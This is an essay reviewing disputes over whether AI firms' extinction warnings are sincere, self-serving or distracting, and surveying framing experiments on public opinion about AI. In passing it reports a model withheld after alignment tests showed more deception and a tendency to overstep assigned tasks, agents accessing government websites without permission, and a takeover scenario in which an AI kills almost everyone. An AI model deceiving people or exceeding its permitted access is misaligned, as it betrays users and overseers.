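In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. He argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, and says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Richard Seymour claims in Jacobin that the warnings are a bid for investment, which leaves less room for them to be sincere.

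The law professor Ryan Calo made a similar point in Undark about the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk of May 2023. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most were genuinely worried. He still called doomsaying "great marketing", arguing that a business that hears AI could end the world will also fear being left behind.

Serazio's own research makes this theory harder to accept. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. They show AI doing things like organizing a book club, not endangering humanity. But commercials are aimed at consumers, and investors may respond to a different pitch.

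At least one investor thinks the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for making the public hostile to AI (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker worried that this hostility was hurting AI companies and would endanger America's lead. Amodei answered that the public had lost trust mainly because the industry hadn't delivered the benefits it promised, such as curing cancer. If Baker and Serazio are each right about a different audience, it is unclear whether the warnings make Anthropic money overall, which makes the alleged motive much less certain.

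The dates are also evidence against the advertising theory. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the worry to promote his company. The company's interests could still affect when he voices it and what he recommends.

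### Warnings as a bid for protective rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry, for example by keeping out competitors. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay shared by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

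A week later, Amodei gave a more useful answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. The lost revenue shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for a principle, but it has little to do with startups. The exemption is directly relevant to the charge, because a company that wanted to use regulation against its weaker rivals would be unlikely to exempt them.

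Rules with fixed costs favour the biggest companies even when they exempt the smallest, so a subtler version of the charge still holds. If complying with a law cost every company above the threshold $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $600 million would spend nearly 1% of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, would spend less than 0.01%. Kahn grants this point but compares AI with restaurants. Big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules.

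Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, adding that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans get their driving licences. People with very different politics also make this accusation. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, an article for the British outlet Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

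The people arguing about Anthropic's motives had interests of their own. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. It also asked whether Anthropic was, since it expressed fear while raising billions. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said his firm had invested in it. His disclosure lets readers discount the praise, but they still have to look at the law to find out whom SB 53 burdens.

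Even a proven case of regulatory capture wouldn't show that AI is safe, just as bootleggers' profits from bans on Sunday alcohol sales didn't show that alcohol was harmless. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bootleggers supported these bans because they brought in customers, while Baptists supported them for moral reasons. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, describing some advocates of regulation as bootleggers.

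### Stories that serve the people who tell them

Some critics attribute the warnings to the AI industry's culture. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay in Prospect, that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He thinks technology companies have promoted a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves", which would make it a sincere ideology rather than a lie. He also complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. That complaint is fair, because people who train models have special knowledge of how the models behave in tests, but not of how governments, armies or electricity companies would respond to a dangerous one.

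The history in Ball's essay doesn't fit his claim that the industry imposed the story. He traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked for AI companies, and to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop their most ambitious work. Alexander adds a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The survey is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond the companies. Alexander also claims that outsiders are just as worried as insiders, but he would need matching figures for company employees to show that.

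James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the charge more systematically in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians when they warn of catastrophe, leave open only the question of who builds AGI when they call it inevitable, and make speed look responsible when they point to less careful rivals. He also notes that researchers have been promising since the mid-20th century that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. He thinks the promised date is always near enough to justify investment and far enough away to postpone accountability.

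O'Sullivan thinks warnings about AI risk help companies avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks the same warnings help Anthropic obtain it. If both more and less regulation would confirm a suspicion of hidden motives, that suspicion is hard to test unless the accuser says in advance which laws a company will support.

O'Sullivan also concedes that the idea of a machine that improves itself goes back to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good, decades before anyone could profit from it, and he credits the rationalists with clarifying questions about control and long-term risk. He shows that money and well-placed supporters helped the idea spread, but an idea can have rich backers and still be true. Shingles, for example, is painful even though drug companies advertise its dangers to sell a vaccine.

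O'Sullivan's argument works better against the conclusions executives draw from AI's danger than against the claim that AI is dangerous. The risk that AI could kill everyone is a reason to stop Anthropic, but it becomes a reason to fund Anthropic if you add that somebody will build AI anyway, so careful people should build it first. If motivated reasoning has affected Amodei's views, it is more likely to have affected that added claim. O'Sullivan's recommendation that the public should decide what kinds of AI to build doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

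### Motives for playing the danger down

An investor whose returns depend on selling AI quickly has an obvious reason to say it is safe. Someone who longs for a future without disease or death also has a reason to want the path there to be safe, even if they own no shares. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) says industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that worries about AI are a paid influence campaign. Johnston admits that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too.

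Alexander argues against arguments from motive but makes a small one in the same post, mentioning in parentheses that Yann LeCun, the pioneer of modern AI who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander defends Amodei by pointing out that his views came before his company. The same defence applies to LeCun, who publicly dismissed the danger for years before he founded his. It is slightly weaker for LeCun because he was already leading AI research at Facebook, whereas Amodei had no job in technology in 2013.

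People who warn about AI can have motives besides money. A charity that exists to prevent extinction would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and a person who has spent twenty years predicting catastrophe would find it painful to admit being wrong. Critics who find the TESCREAL movements repugnant have a reason to deny the danger, because accepting it would mean agreeing with people they despise. Émile Torres is an exception, a critic of the movements who also fears AI.

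### How much a motive should change a listener's mind

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, so how Kekulé thought of it is irrelevant.

Motive becomes relevant when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something. If Amodei publishes an argument that anyone can check, the number of shares he owns makes no difference. But if he says he has seen alarming results inside his company, listeners are relying on his testimony and should ask whether he would have said the same thing if the results had been reassuring.

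Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high. A disinterested expert would give a warning 80% of the time if the risk were high and 10% of the time if it were low. In 1,000 cases, the risk is high in 200, and the expert warns in 160 of those. The expert also warns in 80 of the other 800. Of the 240 warnings, 160 are correct, so a warning raises the probability of high risk to 67%.

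Suppose the speaker gains from giving warnings, and would warn 90% of the time if the risk were high and 60% of the time if it were low. In 1,000 cases, 200 of them high-risk, there would be 180 correct warnings and 480 false alarms, so a warning raises the probability of high risk from 20% to only 27%. A warning from someone who would warn in either case gives the listener no information, and the probability stays at 20%.

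| Speaker | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Probability after a warning | Probability if the speaker doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Someone who gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Someone who always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never happens |

A warning's strength as evidence depends on the ratio between the speaker's chance of giving it when the risk is high and when it is low. This ratio is 8 for the expert, 1.5 for the interested speaker and 1 for the person who always warns. A motive to exaggerate brings the ratio closer to 1. It can make testimony worthless, but it can't by itself push the probability below 20%. For that, the speaker would have to be more likely to warn when the risk was low than when it was high. A company might behave this way if it talked freely about danger until its own tests alarmed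 it and then went quiet. But anyone accusing a company of this would need evidence beyond the fact that it makes money.

Learning a speaker's motive can nevertheless feel like a refutation of the warning. A listener who thought the warning was disinterested raised their estimate from 20% to 67%. When they learn about the speaker's interest, they should lower it to 27%. The whole 40-point drop corrects their earlier mistake. A second listener who had never trusted the speaker should stay at 20%.

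The same calculation applies to reassurance. If an investor would call AI safe 90% of the time when the risk was low and 60% of the time when it was high, the investor's reassurance lowers the probability of high risk from 20% to about 14%. The number of speakers also matters less than it seems to. Five independent warnings from interested speakers would together be nearly as strong evidence as one from the disinterested expert, since five factors of 1.5 multiply to about 7.6. But five executives who own similar shares and read the same forums aren't independent, so their warnings are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

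### Evidence that a motive can't easily explain

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but under certain conditions they admit one that damages the person who made it, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Actions that cost money are informative for the same reason.

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly in alignment tests, showing more deception than its predecessors and a stronger tendency to overstep its assigned tasks. Customers would probably have wanted the model, since people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra,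 especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

OpenAI lost less by postponing the launch than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was also short of computing power, which gave it less to lose from a delay. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The news of the delay also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. A bad release at that moment would have badly damaged the company.

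None of this explains away the test results. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety checks can stop a product, which people who see the company's safety talk as pure marketing would not have predicted. It is weak evidence about extinction risk, because a model that deceives its users is defective even if it could never threaten humanity. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it.

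Individuals have also made sacrifices. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. He was 75 and said it was time to retire, so he gave up less income than a younger colleague would have. The damage to his legacy is more telling, because he was saying that the work that made him famous might end in disaster. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, has said much the same about his own work.

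Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon dropped the demand, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known it would.

It is harder to say what Coxon gave up. Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars in shares. But Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he had probably earned few of them yet. His main loss was the chance to earn the rest, just as the company was preparing to go public. He also gained an audience, which was worth much more to an unknown researcher than to Hinton.

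A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions because they expected Christ to return that October. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore answers the charge that he was saying whatever made him money, but a listener still has to ask what he saw at OpenAI and whether his reasoning from it is sound. Resignations are also a biased sample, because newspapers rarely report when an employee looks at the same evidence and decides to stay.

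Experiments suggest that people use some information about a speaker's motives well. In 1966 Elaine Walster and her colleagues gave students an argument about the powers of the courts and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

However, people may overreact to conflicts of interest. Ralph Barnes and his colleagues reported in 2018 that telling readers about a scientist's conflict of interest reduced their belief in the scientist's claim about as much as an allegation of fraud did. But a study with a commercial sponsor may still be sound, whereas invented data provide no evidence. Neither experiment used a warning about AI, and people might react differently to one because they may disagree about which way the interests of someone like Amodei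 push him.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, during a public argument about AI, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied ever insulting Alexander and praised his integrity. Pinker declined the debate because he thinks such events reward clever put-downs. He still called most doom scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

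That is a good rule, and Pinker hasn't always followed it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who discuss the existential threat from AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The remark about membership is guilt by association. The habit is piling one doubtful assumption on another, and anyone can check whether a particular argument does that. This criticism can be serious. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, there is only about a one in three chance that all of them are true.

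In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, but promised to answer his arguments before attacking his honour. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He held that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that mental abilities tend to rise together in humans, rats and other primates, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

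Alexander's argument about progress is stronger than Pinker's. He could point out that Pinker had doubted in 2023 that chatbots would improve exponentially, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. But a system whose abilities all improve together may still have to wait for experimental results, and we can't infer from a machine's intelligence whether it would harm anyone.

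Pinker's old predictions are facts about Pinker, but unlike a person's sex or lifestyle, they are relevant, because a forecaster's record helps listeners decide how much to trust the next forecast. Alexander's record is open to the same scrutiny. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker's long reply of 23 November, opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025. In one ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander and his co-authors had called 2027 their most likely year, and that it was only about six weeks away. But they meant the year AI would reach human level or beyond, and the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 could end peacefully without refuting the scenario.

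Pinker also dismissed Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points". This objection is to the method and would apply equally to anyone who gave such a number. Each man also has a reputation to protect. Pinker expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Alexander put his name to "AI 2027", so an argument from motive would count about equally against both. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. According to Robbins, their remaining disagreement is about the nature of the machine.

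## What framing experiments on the public have found

People in every camp suspect that the way their opponents talk misleads the public. Andreessen thinks frightening stories turn people against technology that would save them, while critics focused on AI's present harms think talk of extinction makes people overlook those harms. Researchers can test this by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing what the groups think afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups almost certainly comes from the messages rather than from differences between the people who read them.

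### Changing the words and changing the facts

In the best-known framing experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 Americans. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

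Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so only the wording had changed. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this equivalency framing and contrasts it with emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses one relevant consideration over others. For example, people may judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether a reporter treats it as a matter of free speech or public safety, which are separate considerations rather than two wordings of the same one.

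People who reverse their choice when "saved" is changed to "die" seem to have no settled preference, but those who change their minds about a rally after thinking about public safety may have remembered something important. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames sensibly, and a 2024 review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues likewise treats framing effects as a reasonable response to messages that carry different information. Even the disease experiment may show less confusion than it seems to, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Adding the word "exactly" removed the effect in one set of later experiments but not in another.

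An equivalence experiment about AI might tell half the participants that there is a 5% chance AI will wipe out humanity and the other half that there is a 95% chance it won't. Hardly anyone has run experiments like this. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note that almost none of the political science on framing uses logically equivalent descriptions of real problems.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of material about AI's risks, of the sort they might find online. But describing AI in human terms may add a claim as well as change the wording. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program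 as a speaker, which a sentence about its output would not.

Nearly all the other AI experiments test emphasis. Someone who reads a gloomy article about AI's dangers may also learn from it that schools and police forces use AI. If that reader then likes AI less, the experiment can't show whether the tone or the information was the cause.

### How long the effects last

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but almost none on behaviour. The effects on attitudes were small when people saw competing frames, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

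*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reviewed studies that followed people over time and found that most reported framing effects that lasted beyond the first exposure. In one experiment, a single news frame still had visible effects two weeks later. How long an effect lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw opposing frames.

Experiments on AI have mostly measured opinions immediately after people read a message, and have usually presented only one side. Both choices make frames look more powerful than they would be in an ordinary month of news. But experiments can also underestimate the effect of framing, because people in the control group have been reading the news too. If participants have already seen fifty stories about AI and extinction, five more headlines may barely change their opinions, even if the earlier stories changed them substantially.

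### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Meredith Whittaker called the extinction story a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. That October, Joy Buolamwini said the story was diverting money and legislators' attention.

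Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned remarks like these into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
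- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with AI's current harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. Swoboda and his co-authors, who are mostly philosophers, reject most of the first and doubt the second. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but readers can check the reasoning.

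They note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and attribute this more to ChatGPT than to talk of extinction. They are probably right about the size of the boom, but they go too far in saying there is no evidence that the talk raised investment. Worry about how others would build AI was one reason the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started their companies, and investors have since given both enormous sums.

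Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and usually got the policies they wanted by downplaying risks. Executives' influence comes from their money and position, which they would have even if nobody mentioned extinction. Warnings of catastrophe also give governments a reason to regulate AI companies now, so an executive who wanted to avoid regulation would be foolish to spread them.

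The evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues mention that in February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to an embarrassing failure even if it would rather discuss something else. Amodei and other company leaders have since written at length about future dangers, which makes the claim about steering more plausible than it was in 2024.

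President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. He changed direction a year later and signed SB 53, a law on the largest developers' safety protocols. Lawmakers have begun to act on catastrophic risk, but this supports the distraction argument only if they neglected something else to do so.

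Attention is limited, as the argument's second premise requires, but people who start worrying about extinction could take the time from an unrelated interest such as football rather than from biased algorithms. They might even become more interested in biased algorithms. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Google search data are mixed: after accounting for interest in AI generally, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League but fewer for copyright.

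None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction; the grant might have been even bigger. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias and abuse from a model's training data helps with present harms but, on some accounts, would do nothing about existential risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which is fair, but that doesn't show the argument is false.

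Calling something a distraction also presupposes that it matters less than what it draws attention away from. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, summarizes the opposing view that even a small chance of a big enough disaster deserves attention. People who disagree about the chance of extinction will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree about how time and money are being spent.

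### Testing the argument on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people who had just read extinction stories worried less about AI's present harms, as they should if such stories distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

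Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

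Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the group that read about existential threats differed from the group that read nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means the experiment did not use that measure. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance.

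| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
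| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

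One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction, the probability of a result at least that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Missing the threshold so narrowly is little reason to dismiss the result. A better reason to doubt it is that it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of one.

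Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This is a more cautious claim than the one in the journal article's title.

### Where distraction could still happen

A participant can rate their concern about both extinction and bias at ten, but newspapers, foundations and legislators have limited space, money and time. Talk of extinction could therefore still draw these away from present harms, even if the public worries about those harms as much as ever. Buolamwini's complaint in 2023 was about money and legislators, so asking 10,800 members of the public how worried they are doesn't test it.

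At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. A few officials made this choice, and the public may have been just as worried about bias after the summit as before.

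Asking people to rate a harm also reminds them of it. Someone absorbed in stories about superintelligence might never think of biased hiring software until a researcher mentions it, and then rate it as very serious. To find out what comes to mind unprompted, a researcher could ask people to name their main worries about AI or to divide an imaginary $100 between causes. A field experiment on legislators gives more direct evidence about officials than any survey of the public.

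Some campaigners think extinction stories fail to hold people's attention. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the think tank CFG and two partner organizations, argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about closer harms such as losing their jobs. If that is right, people worried about extinction risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

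### Articles for and against AI

A survey experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 measured how much a single article can change people's views. In May 2024, a control group of 1,330 Americans read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 also read a mock news article of about 400 words, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", on how AI would bring better diagnoses, safer streets and personal tutoring. A further 877 read an equally long article on the same topics that stressed the dangers, such as pupils who never learn to write.

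All answers were on seven-point scales. The favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, and the critical article lowered them by 0.80. Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the favourable article and fell by 0.67 after the critical one. The critical article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one did not reduce it. People who read the critical article also became less confident that science in general solves problems.

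These are large effects for two minutes' reading, but they may be slightly exaggerated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule removed nobody from the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the other two groups were therefore more patient on average than the control group, and might have had somewhat different opinions to begin with.

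Much shorter messages have much smaller effects. Bingaman and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read one sentence about AI making life better and 55% of those who read one sentence about how it "could spell the end of humanity". The comparison with full articles is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that a phrase alone has little effect and that an article's effect comes mostly from its examples and reasons.

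Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment on a narrower question. They divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a different short text. Two texts described how AI saves energy, and two described how much energy it uses. Within each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet.

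Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100, and the control group's average was 8.5. The positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. Opinions about policy changed much less. On a similar 200-point scale, the negative texts increased support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points. That result was significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in the more common two-sided test. Evidently, not everyone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity concludes that the government should act. Many already thought it should, since support for the rules averaged 42 in the control group.

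The positive texts described AI that makes buildings more efficient. Among policies, they had the biggest effect on the one that matched this message, raising support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points. They also made people keener on AI-controlled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, and more willing to pay for a chatbot, which is unrelated to building efficiency. The negative texts had no clear effect on which appliances people wanted, but they made people say they would use AI less. Because the positive texts were about a specific use of AI and the negative texts were about AI in general, the experiment can't show whether good news changes what people buy more than bad news, or specific news more than general news.

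Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The source could still matter in other cases, because neither had an obvious stake in the issue. They didn't attribute a warning to an AI company, so we can't tell from their results whether people discount warnings from those who profit by them.

People in every group that read a text, positive or negative, also rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment lower than people in the control group rated theirs. Reading one side of the subject seems to have made people realize how little they knew about it.

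### Making a distant danger feel close

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, which makes it hard to picture one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people imagine dangers they had never experienced. Participants described their circumstances to a system built on large language models. The system then started a story about the participant's life after some event and suggested continuations as the participant wrote. The stories dealt with risks other than AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, cuts to research training had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

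Some participants instead read a prepared story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the prepared one, by 0.36 standard deviations for research cuts and 0.38 for satellites. An increase of 0.38 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a typical group to about the 65th percentile.

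Feeling closer to a danger did not always change what people wanted the government to do. For satellites, the personal story increased support for action by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the prepared one. For research cuts, the increase was 0.16, and support after the personal story did not differ significantly from support among people who had written about celebrities or other unrelated subjects. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that science funding is more polarizing. But they also went from two attitude questions to seven between the experiments, so better measurement could explain part of the gap.

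Attitudes to science funding changed mainly among people who knew little about it. People who knew more felt somewhat closer to the danger but kept their opinions. If the same is true of AI risk, personal stories would have had more effect in 2022 than they would now.

A campaigner who used this method to warn of human extinction from AI would give people a vivid scene but no new evidence that it will happen. The experiment can't show whether people would then overrate the danger because they can picture it so easily, or had underrated it before because they couldn't picture it at all.

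### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, randomly varied the proposals people judged instead of the messages they read. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. Each plan put innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each affected people's choices.

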